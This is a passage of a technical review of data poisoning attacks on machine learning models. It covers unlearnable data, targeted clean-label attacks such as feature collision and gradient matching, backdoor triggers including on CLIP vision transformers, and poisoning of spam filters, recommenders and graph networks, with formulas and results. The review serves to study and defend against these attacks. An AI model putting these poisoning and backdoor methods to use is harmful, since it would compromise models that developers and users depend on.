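The equation also shows when an attacker can't reach the target weights. For logistic regression, the dot product of a poison point's gradient with the target weights can't fall below about −0.28, whatever the point's features. If this dot product averages 0.56 over the clean data, the attacker needs about two poison points for every clean one. Least squares has no such limit, which is why one point with an unrestricted label could lower the slope as far as the attacker liked.

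The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost with 3% poison. The label flips follow a fixed rule and involve no optimisation.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | Two-player | Gradient Canceling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 | about 23 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
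| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95 | 0.16 | not run | 5.54 | 13.73 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65 | not run | not run | 4.42 | 13.22 |

(CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs, and the ResNets are deeper convolutional networks.)

The Gradient Canceling figures depend heavily on letting the poisoned pixels take values outside the range found in the clean images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the pixels to that range, the convolutional network on MNIST lost 5.87 points of accuracy instead of 9.55, and the accuracy losses of the other two MNIST models roughly halved.

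To reach the damaged target models exactly, the attacker would need between about 1 and 2.5 poison points per clean point. But on CIFAR-10, 3% poison did nearly two thirds of the damage that the target model would have done. The threshold therefore limits which model an attacker can produce, but is a much weaker guide to how much accuracy they can destroy.

Neural networks look more robust than logistic regression in the two-player results for MNIST if one compares the rise in error in percentage points, but less robust if one compares the proportional rise. The convolutional network's error more than doubled, from 0.87% to 1.98%, while logistic regression's rose by about a third, from 7.65% to 10.44%.

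### Silencing neurons

A more recent attack, from *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), uses much less poison. It exploits the fact that a ReLU neuron whose input is negative for every training example outputs only zeros and receives no gradient, so it may never recover. The attacker builds a damaged copy of the network in which many neurons are likely to end up in this state, and computes each class's gradient on that copy. The attacker then generates images whose gradients point in the same direction and adds them to the training set of a new network.

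Adding 200 such images (0.33% poison), all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 images in MNIST cut accuracy from about 96% to 86–88% in most tests. The evidence is thin because each test was a single run of one small network, trained for only five passes through the data. Adding 2,000 images spread over all ten digits did almost no lasting damage. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so a loss of nine or ten points could mean that the network stopped recognising one digit, with little harm to the rest, but overall accuracy isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

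### Unlearnable data

In another line of work, the attacker is usually the owner of the data, who slightly alters every image before release to prevent unauthorised training, while leaving the labels correct. Researchers call the result unlearnable data, though *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists several other names, including "availability attacks" and "delusive attacks".

The usual explanation is that the network learns a shortcut. If every CIFAR-10 image gets its own random noise, a network trained on them still reaches about 90% accuracy. If all the images in a class get the same random pattern instead, accuracy on clean images falls to about 10%, which is no better than guessing. The pattern predicts the label perfectly, so the network can ignore the rest of the image, but clean test images don't contain the pattern.

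Two older methods optimise the noise on a surrogate network. Error-minimising noise makes each image so easy to classify that a network learns little from its content. Error-maximising noise makes the surrogate misclassify the image, for example by giving a picture of a dog faint features that the surrogate associates with cats. A network trained on such pictures learns to associate those features with dogs. Both methods require a surrogate trained on the data set, and the main error-maximising poison for CIFAR-10 took about six hours to generate on four graphics processors.

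### Noise from an autoregressive process

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) showed in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* that the attacker needs neither the surrogate nor the rest of the data set. The attack targets an ordinary image classifier. "Autoregressive" in the title describes the noise, in which each value is a fixed weighted sum of earlier ones.

A one-dimensional example shows why such noise makes a good shortcut. Suppose each value is the average of the previous two. Starting from 0 and 8 gives 0, 8, 4, 6, 5, while starting from 8 and 0 gives 8, 0, 4, 2, 3. The sequences look different, but a filter that averages two consecutive values and subtracts the next one gives zero everywhere on both. The same filter generally gives nonzero values on noise made with a different rule.

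For images, the attacker picks a random rule for each colour channel of each class. They fill the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slide a 3×3 window across the image, computing the ninth pixel from the other eight. They cut off the random edges, scale the noise down and add it to the picture. Every image gets different noise, so averaging a class's images doesn't reveal it, as it would if they all shared one pattern. But convolutional networks can detect the rules with their small local filters, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues hand-designed a three-layer network that identifies them perfectly.

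Training on these images lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.62% to 11.75% on clean CIFAR-10, and from 75.30% to 4.24% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Across seven network designs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 9% and 20%. The highest score came from a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on convolutions in the same way.

The next table shows how common countermeasures change the CIFAR-10 results in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*. Mixup trains on blends of two images. Adversarial training alters each training image to make it as hard as possible to classify, with changes limited here to a radius of 0.5, half the size of the poison.

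| Noise | Ordinary training | With Mixup | Noise half as strong | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.62 | | | 81.19 |
| Error-maximising | 16.84 | 30.52 | 25.04 | 81.15 |
| Error-minimising | 26.94 | 43.36 | 48.07 | 83.04 |
| One random pattern per class | 18.45 | 23.64 | 93.76 | 80.11 |
| Autoregressive | 11.75 | 11.40 | 14.28 | 81.27 |

(One table in the paper swaps the first figures for error-maximising and error-minimising noise. The figures here follow the two tables that agree.)

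Mixup and weaker noise hardly help against the autoregressive poison, because scaling the noise doesn't change the rule it follows. Adversarial training works against all the poisons, but it takes more computation and lowers accuracy by about 12 points even on clean data.

An experiment in the later paper *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) directly supports the shortcut explanation. A network trained on autoregressive poison classified every test image correctly when the images carried their own class's noise, and none correctly when they carried another class's. It is less clear whether a single property explains all unlearnable data. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) lists several competing explanations, including that a simple linear classifier can tell the noise of different classes apart.

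### All of the data or only some

Unlearnable data lower accuracy much less when even a modest share of the training set is clean. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, a ResNet-18 trained only on images with error-minimising noise reached 19.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With noise on 80% of the images, it reached 86.85%, and with noise on 60%, 91.90%. The network can't use the noise as a shortcut on the clean images, so it has to learn what the pictures show to fit them.

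The noise mostly spoils the images that carry it and does limited harm to what the network learns from the others. In experiments by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a network trained only on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 reached 87.90% accuracy, and adding the other four fifths with autoregressive noise reduced this to 83.28%. The harm was greater when clean data were scarce. With 5% clean, accuracy fell from 74.97% to 62.69%. The attacker may not need to see the whole data set to make the noise, but must control nearly all of it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the server that hosts the images.

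Methods designed for one setting can fail in the other. When Lu, Kamath and Yu added images with error-minimising noise as 3% poison, a ResNet-18 lost only 0.19 points of accuracy, compared with 5.54 for the two-player attack. Maximising the training loss had failed with a small share of poison, but it reduced accuracy to 16.65% when the attacker altered every image. The network then had no clean data to fit, although this version also put no explicit limit on the size of the changes.

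### Pretrained networks

Most of these tests train the victim from scratch, whereas developers often start from a network already trained on other images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that such pretraining undoes much of the protection. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% accuracy after further training on clean CIFAR-10 and 61.82% after training on images with error-minimising noise. With five other kinds of unlearnable data, its accuracy ranged from 23% to 83%. The network already recognises useful features, so it depends less on the shortcut.

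Their own method, BAIT, is designed for pretrained victims. It uses a pretrained surrogate and looks several training steps ahead, much as back-gradient optimisation does. The surrogate learns to give altered images their true labels, while the attacker adjusts the noise so that the cat pattern overrides a picture of a dog and the surrogate labels it "cat". BAIT cut the same ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%, but on CIFAR-100 four pretrained networks still scored between 21% and 28%, far above the 1% expected from guessing. The victims were also fairly weak, scoring 84–88% on clean CIFAR-10, less than Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The main comparison doesn't include autoregressive noise.

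The owner of the data can't respond to new countermeasures once the images are public. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* repeats the objection that published data must withstand future methods as well as current ones, and *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) already lists tools that use image-generating models to filter out the noise. A network with poor test accuracy may also still have learned something useful. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works on unlearnable data and on making models forget, found that small changes to a trained network's weights can recover knowledge that the noise seemed to have hidden.

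## How can poison change only chosen predictions of a neural network?

An attacker who alters 1% of the training images can often make a neural network misclassify one chosen photograph while barely changing its accuracy on everything else. The attacker only has to change the network's prediction for that photograph, so measuring accuracy on a validation set won't reveal the attack.

Researchers developed four main ways of doing this between 2017 and 2020. To compare them, suppose that an attacker has a photograph of a bird, $x_t$, which they can't alter, and wants a network trained on CIFAR-10 to label it "dog". They may alter or add 500 images, compared with 50,000 in the training set. The attacker's loss is

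$$A(\theta) = L(x_t, \text{dog};\, \theta),$$

which is low when a network with parameters $\theta$ labels the bird as a dog. Solving the bilevel problem exactly is hopeless for a large network, so each method replaces it with something easier.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much one training item affects one prediction, without retraining the model. Statisticians have used such estimates since the 1970s to find data points that dominate a fit, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to image classifiers. If training gives slightly more weight to one image $z$, the attacker's loss changes, per unit of extra weight, by

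$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta A^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Differentiating this with respect to the pixels of $z$ shows the attacker how to alter them. For continuous data, as Koh and Liang note, the attack is mathematically equivalent to the one on support vector machines by Biggio and colleagues. They made it much cheaper by approximating $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta A$ once per target, without ever building $H$, and reusing the result for every training image.

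The estimate is accurate only if the model changes little. In the least-squares example from the first section, the poison point $(2,-2)$ lowered the slope from 1 to $1/9$. Under the influence formula, the estimated rise in slope from removing it is 0.49, but the true rise is 0.89. If each clean point appeared 100 times, the estimate would be 0.0157 and the true rise 0.0159.

Koh and Liang tested the attack on Inception v3, a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. They retrained only its last layer, on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. For each of 591 correctly classified test images, they adjusted training images in 100 small steps, retraining the layer after each step. Altering one training image flipped 57% of the predictions, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Ambiguous training images were especially useful to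 the attacker. Altering one photograph that showed both a dog and a fish flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 pictures of one dog.

The altered images had to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the originals, which made the changes invisible. Taken literally, this requirement means that saving an altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the poison.

Retraining only the last layer is logistic regression on the outputs of the layers below, which is a convex problem. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the attack works when the whole network is trained. Koh and Liang also expect the attack to get harder as the training set grows, because it exploits directions in which the training images vary little.

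In the bird example, the attacker would need the training images and the trained network, and would change up to 500 images together. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out that the usual estimate can be inaccurate for groups of training items, because removing a group can change the parameters substantially. Their second-order correction improved the estimates for linear models.

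### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a method that doesn't require the training set. Let $f(x)$ be the numbers, called features, that the network passes to its last layer. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture of a dog, $b$, and looks for

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_t)\rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b\rVert^2.$$

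The first term makes the picture's features in the network resemble the bird's, and the second keeps the picture looking like the dog to a person, so the attack is clean-label. Each round takes a gradient step on the first term and then pulls the pixels part of the way back towards $b$. Both goals can be met because small changes to thousands of pixel values can add up to a large change in the features.

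The last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in feature space. If the victim retrains only that layer, the boundary has to rotate to put the poison on the dog side. The bird has almost the same features as the poison, so it usually ends up on the dog side too. On the same task of telling dogs from fish, adding one poison image per target flipped the prediction for all 1,099 targets. The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

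That perfect score depended on a favourable setting. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences, reports that an attacker using 500 poison images against a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 succeeded in only 15–35% of trials, depending on how much each pixel could change. That network's last layer, with 512 features and ten classes, has about 5,000 weights, far too few to fit 50,000 images individually, which may explain much of the difference. A later variant, bullseye polytope, surrounds the target with poisons in feature space and succeeded in 95–100% of the same trials.

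If the victim retrains the whole network, the earlier layers change as well. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the features before and after such training. The poison had moved back among the images of its own class, while the target stayed where it was and the decision boundary hardly moved. The collision had relied on a flaw in how the earlier layers computed features, and training on the correctly labelled poison repaired it.

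To make the attack work again, they blended a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 different base images. This made it harder for the earlier layers to separate the target from all the poisons at once. A small pretrained network then classified a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. In a similar test on airplanes, success rose from 53% to 70% when the attacker targeted the airplanes that the clean network was least sure about. But the copy became noticeable at 50% opacity, and the victim network in these tests still started from pretrained weights.

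### Gradient matching

Training from random weights is harder to attack because the attacker can't know what features the network will compute. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the first clean-label attack to succeed in this setting. The attacker returns to the bilevel problem and differentiates through a few training steps at a time, averaging over many networks. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Witches' Brew* that this takes as much computation as training for about 8,900 passes through the data.

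Their own method, gradient matching, starts from what an unrestricted attacker would do, which is to add the bird to the training set with the label "dog". Each training step would then include the gradient $\nabla_\theta A$, which teaches the network the wrong answer. A clean-label attacker can't add that image, but can alter $P$ real pictures of dogs so that their combined gradient points in the same direction. The attacker minimises

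$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta A,\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \Delta_i,\, \text{dog})\Big),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change to picture $i$ and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way.

No single poison needs to resemble the target, because only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match. For example, suppose a network has two parameters and the attacker wants a gradient along $(1,0)$. The gradients of two poisons, $(3,4)$ and $(3,-4)$, each point about 53 degrees away from that direction, but their sum, $(6,0)$, points along it.

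A small gradient-descent step of size $\alpha$ with gradient $g$ changes the attacker's loss $A$ by about $-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta A \cdot g$. Ordinary training therefore also lowers the attacker's loss as long as the angle between the two gradients stays below 90 degrees. The attacker matches the gradients on only one trained network and relies on the match carrying over to the different weights that the victim's network passes through. In one test, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data.

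Geiping and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. They chose ten random targets and trained eight new networks for each. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the network gave the target the attacker's label:

| Method | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25 | 90.00 |
| MetaPoison | 35.00 | 42.50 |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.75 | 3.75 |
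| Feature collision | 52.50 | 1.25 |

Feature collision almost never worked on the deeper network. (Most attacks on the six-layer network could change pixels by up to 32 out of 255, compared with 16 for ResNet-18, so the columns aren't directly comparable.)

The attacker also has to anticipate data augmentation, the random shifting and mirroring of images during training. Poison designed without augmentation succeeded in every trial against a model trained without it, but in only 32.5% of trials against a model trained with it. Applying the same random changes while designing the poison raised that rate to 91.25%.

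On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images changed the chosen prediction for eight of ten targets, with one training run per target. Designing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

Gradient matching works less well when the attacker has several targets, because the same poison has to match the gradients of all of them. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the success rate fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. Poisoning 4% of the data raised the rate for four targets only to 65%. The poison is also less effective on network designs that the attacker didn't prepare for.

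### Backdoors

Backdoors came before both feature collision and gradient matching, and in their basic form they require no optimisation by the attacker. The attacker adds a trigger to some training images, labels them with a chosen class $y^*$, and leaves the rest to ordinary training. If $\tau(x)$ is image $x$ with the trigger added, the training loss becomes

$$\sum_i L(x_i, y_i;\, \theta) + \sum_j L(\tau(x_j), y^*;\, \theta).$$

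The network can lower the second sum by learning to detect the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed this in *BadNets* on MNIST, using a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They tried all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. With the trigger present, the network gave the false digit at least 99.9% of the time, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

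They then attacked a detector of US traffic signs, using stickers as triggers. The network classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. It also classified a real photograph of a stop sign with a yellow note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a side effect that a careful buyer could notice.

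The backdoor partly survived when a victim adapted the network to Swedish signs by retraining only its final layers. On signs with the trigger, accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a network that never had the backdoor. The earlier layers still contained neurons that responded only to the trigger.

Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who trains the network for the victim and can change the training settings. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) assumes an attacker who can only add labelled images and knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. In that paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked face recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

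Their simplest attack fits the bird example best. The attacker takes one face, makes five copies with slight random noise, and labels them as somebody else. In ten repetitions, the network always gave the false name to the original picture and to new noisy copies of it. The data set has 600,000 images but only about 470 per person on average, so the five poisoned images would be about 1% of a typical person's images.

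A pattern that works on any face takes more poison. With purple sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poison images gave a success rate of about 90%. With black-framed glasses made faint enough to escape notice in the training images, 57 gave only 7.25%, and it took 577 to exceed 90%. Chen and colleagues also photographed five volunteers wearing real sunglasses. With 40 poison images, the attack worked on every photograph of two volunteers, but even 200 were not enough for it to work on every photograph of the other three.

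These attacks depend on false labels, which anyone comparing the images with their labels could spot. Clean-label backdoor attacks add the trigger only to images that already belong to the chosen class. Han and colleagues tested four of them on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poison images, and the poisoned models assigned the attacker's label to 90–94% of test images with the trigger. Without control of the labels, however, attackers again need some computation. In one of the four attacks, they optimise the trigger on a surrogate model, and in the other three, they have to select which images to poison.

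### A common principle

All four methods poison the data so that the training gradients also lower the attacker's loss. Gradient matching does this explicitly. Geiping and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that other poisoning attacks may align the training gradients with the attacker's as a side effect, and the formulas show why.

A mislabelled copy of the bird produces the gradient $\nabla_\theta A$ itself, whatever the network's current weights, so the attacker has nothing to compute. A trigger with a false label has much the same effect on every image that carries the trigger. The influence formula multiplies $\nabla_\theta A$ by the training image's gradient, with $H^{-1}$ between them to account for how strongly the other training images counteract the change.

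Feature collision matches the gradient in the last layer alone. For a standard classifier with last-layer weights $W$, that part of the gradient is

$$\nabla_W L(x, y) = \big(q(x) - e_y\big)\, f(x)^\top,$$

where $q(x)$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for class $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Since $q(x)$ depends only on the features and $W$, a poison with the bird's features and the label "dog" has exactly the same last-layer gradient as the mislabelled bird. Nothing forces the gradients in the earlier layers to match, so the attack loses its grip once those layers can change.

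The table shows what each method requires in the bird example:

| Method | What the attacker computes | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | The effect of each pixel on the trained model, repeatedly | The training set and the trained network | Pixels of training images |
| Feature collision | Pictures of dogs with the bird's features | The pretrained network | Pixels of a few images |
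| Gradient matching | Pictures of dogs with the right combined gradient | The network design, plus a trained copy | Pixels of up to 500 images |
| Mislabelled copies | Nothing beyond random noise | Nothing about the model or data | A few images and their labels |
| Trigger with a false label | Nothing | Nothing about the model or data | Images, their labels and the test input |

This attacker can't alter the photograph of the bird, so a trigger wouldn't help. Triggers suit an attacker who will control the input later but doesn't yet know which image they will use.

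### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests confirm that gradient matching is strong on average, but show that its success depends heavily on the target. Han and colleagues attacked 20 targets on CIFAR-10, using 500 poison images for each. Gradient matching succeeded in 75% of trials when pixels could change by up to 8 out of 255, in 95% with a limit of 16, and in 100% with a limit of 22.

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 attacks, trying to get each of 100 airplane images classified as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials per attack. Gradient matching succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but success varied by attack, with 59% of attacks working in every trial and 17% working in fewer than 40% of trials.

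They found that the easiest targets tend to be images whose classification by a clean network changes during training. They trained 100 clean networks and counted how often each one classified an image correctly over 40 passes through the data. Gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 airplanes classified correctly most often, compared with 93.83% on the 50 classified correctly least often. A network's confidence at the end of training did not reliably distinguish easy targets from hard ones, since it could be above 99% for both.

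The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. For about 13% of the image and target-class pairs that Xu and colleagues studied, the clean network already gave the attacker's label. They removed these pairs from a later, more detailed analysis, but apparently not from this comparison. The score also identifies extremes better than it ranks ordinary images. For 200 randomly chosen airplane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet, it didn't predict success consistently.

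Both studies used ResNet-18 and VGG, convolutional networks designed about a decade ago. Neither tested a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. There appears to be no comparable recent test of influence-based poisoning, feature collision or gradient matching on vision transformers.

There is more evidence for backdoors. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) tests an attack on four vision transformers from CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions. The trigger is a concept, such as an engine, instead of an added pattern. The attack succeeded every time on all four models, while accuracy on clean images stayed between 96% and 98%. In tests on CIFAR-10, it succeeded every time even when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. However, the attacker has full access to the data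 and the training, so the setting is closer to BadNets than to that of Chen and colleagues. Vision transformers may also be harder to protect, since *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that defences that work well on convolutional networks do significantly worse on them.

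## What changes when the training data are words, links or clicks?

Words, links and clicks can change only in whole steps, so an attacker who follows a gradient has to round the result, which can weaken the attack or leave it with no effect. The attacker can make a whole change from the start instead, but the gradient may give a poor estimate of its effect. In the least-squares example, the gradient at the poison point $(2,-2)$ predicts that moving the point one unit to the right will lower the slope by 0.27, but the full move lowers it by only 0.18. With text, the change with the best calculated effect may also produce a sentence that no reader would accept.

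Attackers have found several ways around this problem. Some follow a rule that needs no gradient. Others treat the data as real numbers and round the results, use the gradient only to rank discrete changes, or search a continuous space that a neural network has learned.

### Filling spam with ordinary words

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, poisoned SpamBayes, a filter that learns a spam score for every word. If word $w$ appears in $N_S(w)$ of the $N_S$ spam emails and $N_H(w)$ of the $N_H$ legitimate ones, its raw score is

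$$P(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}.$$

The filter adjusts the scores of rare words, combines the most telling scores in each message, and labels the message legitimate, unsure or spam.

The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. The victim correctly treats them as spam, and the next round of training raises the spam score of every word in them. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam emails and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a word appears in 5 of the spam emails and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.09. Retraining with 101 added attack emails that contain the word raises its score to 0.68.

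The attacker doesn't need a gradient to find the best attack email. Adding a word to the email raises that word's spam score without changing the scores of other words, and a higher word score never makes a message look less like spam. The best attack email therefore contains every word that the victim might receive. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and with the 90,000 most common words in a collection of online discussions, which include slang and misspellings.

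With 10,000 training emails, the second list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when attack emails made up 1% of the training set. But the attack emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or about 86% of the total. Whether the attack is small depends on whether its budget is counted in messages or words.

The attacker can also target one expected email, such as a competitor's bid, by guessing some of its words. With 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the label of 60% of the targets. The 60% figure is rough because there were only 20 targets.

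### Poisoning before 2012

The SpamBayes attack came four years before the attack on support vector machines by Biggio and colleagues, and it wasn't the first. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test data. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming also tried flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained one made-up word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 real spam emails through, and Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning is "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

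Other systems had come under attack by then. Nelson and colleagues cite two papers from 2006 on poisoning systems that learn to recognise malicious network traffic. *The Like Trap* (2026) traces "shilling" attacks, in which fake accounts promote a product to a recommender system, back to 2004.

These early attacks altered words, ratings and network traffic, and the attacks on spam filters required little more than knowing the victim's language. The field therefore did not begin with white-box attacks on continuous data. That description fits the start of a narrower line of work, in which the attacker knows the learner and uses its gradients to compute the poison. The 2012 paper did much to establish this line of work.

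### Fake ratings and clicks

A recommender predicts what a user will like from a large, mostly empty table of users and items. An attacker can add rows to this table by opening fake accounts. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019), early shilling attackers chose most of the items in each row at random. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016), Li, Wang and colleagues used gradients to choose the ratings instead.

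The recommenders they attacked include one that learns a vector $u_i$ for each user and $v_j$ for each item, and predicts the rating $u_i \cdot v_j$. At the end of training, each item's vector satisfies

$$\lambda v_j = \sum_i (M_{ij} - u_i \cdot v_j)\, u_i,$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the rating that user $i$ gave item $j$, $\lambda$ is a penalty on large values, and the sum covers everyone who rated the item, including the fake users. Differentiating this equation shows how a fake rating moves the item's vector, and with it the predictions for real users.

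The ratings can vary smoothly, but a fake user either rates an item or doesn't. In the simpler version of the attack, Li and colleagues choose the items at random and optimise only the ratings. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, this did the most damage of the methods they tested, but a statistical test could distinguish the fake users from real ones by the films they rated. In a second version, each fake user starts with typical ratings for every film. The attacker optimises these ratings with some random noise, then keeps only the strongest few. This was slightly less damaging, but the same test could no longer detect the fake users. Both versions end by cutting ratings back to the allowed range, but neither rounds them to the stars that a real user would have to enter, so the experiments leave out the last step of a real attack.

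In *IndirectAD* (2025), Mao, Wang and colleagues try to reduce the number of fake accounts an attack needs. They say that earlier attacks typically needed more than 1% of a platform's users, or more than 10,000 accounts on a site with a million. An unpopular item is hard to promote directly, so the attacker picks a second item that is easier to promote and has the fake accounts click on both. The recommender learns to associate the two. To choose the second item, the attacker runs one round of optimisation for each candidate on a surrogate model and picks the one that lowers the attack loss most. The attacker sees half of the users' data and doesn't know the victim's model.

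The table shows how often, in per cent, the promoted item appeared in a target user's top 20 recommendations when the victim and surrogate models were of the same type. Fake accounts made up 0.1% of users.

| Data set | Fake accounts | No attack | Earlier attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Steam games | 15 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
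| MovieLens | 3 | 5.36 | 5.57 | 6.51 |

The gains are large in relative terms but come from few users. All the results for books are multiples of 0.0952%, which suggests about 1,050 test users, 12 of whom saw the promoted book. Mao and colleagues also report that the attack works with half as many accounts. On MovieLens, that means a single fake user, and the rate rose from 5.82% to 6.20%. But the rate without any attack differed by more than that between the two sets of runs (5.36% and 5.82%).

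Other recent work extends these attacks on recommenders. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) adds generated reviews to the fake ratings to make the profiles more convincing. *The Like Trap* describes poisoning a recommender whose users are language-model agents, and *AlignPoison* (2026) covers attacks on recommenders that generate their suggestions.

### Categories in a table

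Tables of customers or patients mix numbers with categories such as occupation. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, turn each category into a number so that one gradient-based trigger can cover every column. If a category occurs $c$ times and the most common one occurs $c_{\max}$ times, its number is

$$r = \frac{c_{\max} - c}{c_{\max} - 1}.$$

The most common category becomes 0 and a category that occurs once becomes 1. Tiny offsets separate equally common categories, so the attacker can always convert each number back to its category.

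Suppose a column contains 61 clerks, 31 nurses and 11 pilots, encoded as 0, 0.5 and about 0.83. If the trigger adds 0.4 to this column and the attacker rounds to the nearest category, a clerk becomes a nurse and a nurse becomes a pilot. If it adds only 0.2, a clerk stays a clerk and that part of the trigger disappears. The order reflects only how common each category is, so the "smallest" change may make little sense. Here, a pilot is closer to a nurse than to a clerk only because clerks are more common.

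The attacker trains a model on the converted table, selects the rows that are closest to the target class according to the model, and optimises the trigger on them. The attacker then adds the trigger to some rows, changes their labels, and converts the table back to ordinary categories. Tajalli and colleagues tested the attack on five data sets and four types of model, including XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The success rate reached 100% in some tests, and the attack also worked on a commercial Google service. In their "black-box" setting, the attacker doesn't know the model but has all the training data, which this report calls grey-box.

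### Editing links

A graph neural network classifies a node, such as a paper in a citation network, using the node's features and those of its neighbours. Changing a link can therefore affect nodes that the attacker never touches. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, wanted to raise the classification error over the whole graph by adding and removing links.

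The Cora-ML citation network has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. An attacker who may change 5% of the links has more than $10^{1700}$ ways to choose which pairs of papers to connect or disconnect, far too many to try.

Zügner and Günnemann treat the table of links as real numbers just long enough to compute a gradient. As in back-gradient optimisation, they differentiate through the training steps of a surrogate. They then score each pair of nodes by

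$$S_{uv} = (1 - 2a_{uv})\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_{uv}},$$

where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the link exists and 0 if it doesn't, and $\ell$ is the classification loss after training. The factor in front reverses the sign for existing links, which the attacker can only remove. The attacker changes the pair with the highest score, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Every step is a whole change, so there is nothing to round at the end.

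The attacker knows the graph and a tenth of the node labels, but not the victim's model. To estimate the loss on the other nodes, the attacker uses a surrogate model's predictions as their labels. The edits to the graph must also leave the distribution of links per node almost unchanged.

The table shows the error rate, in per cent, of a standard graph network after changes to 5% of the links. The simple attack uses the true labels of all nodes to remove links within classes and add links between classes at random.

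| Graph | No attack | Simple attack | Gradient-ranked links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (citations) | 16.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 28.5 | 28.9 | 34.6 |
| PolBlogs (political blogs) | 6.4 | 11.2 | 22.5 |

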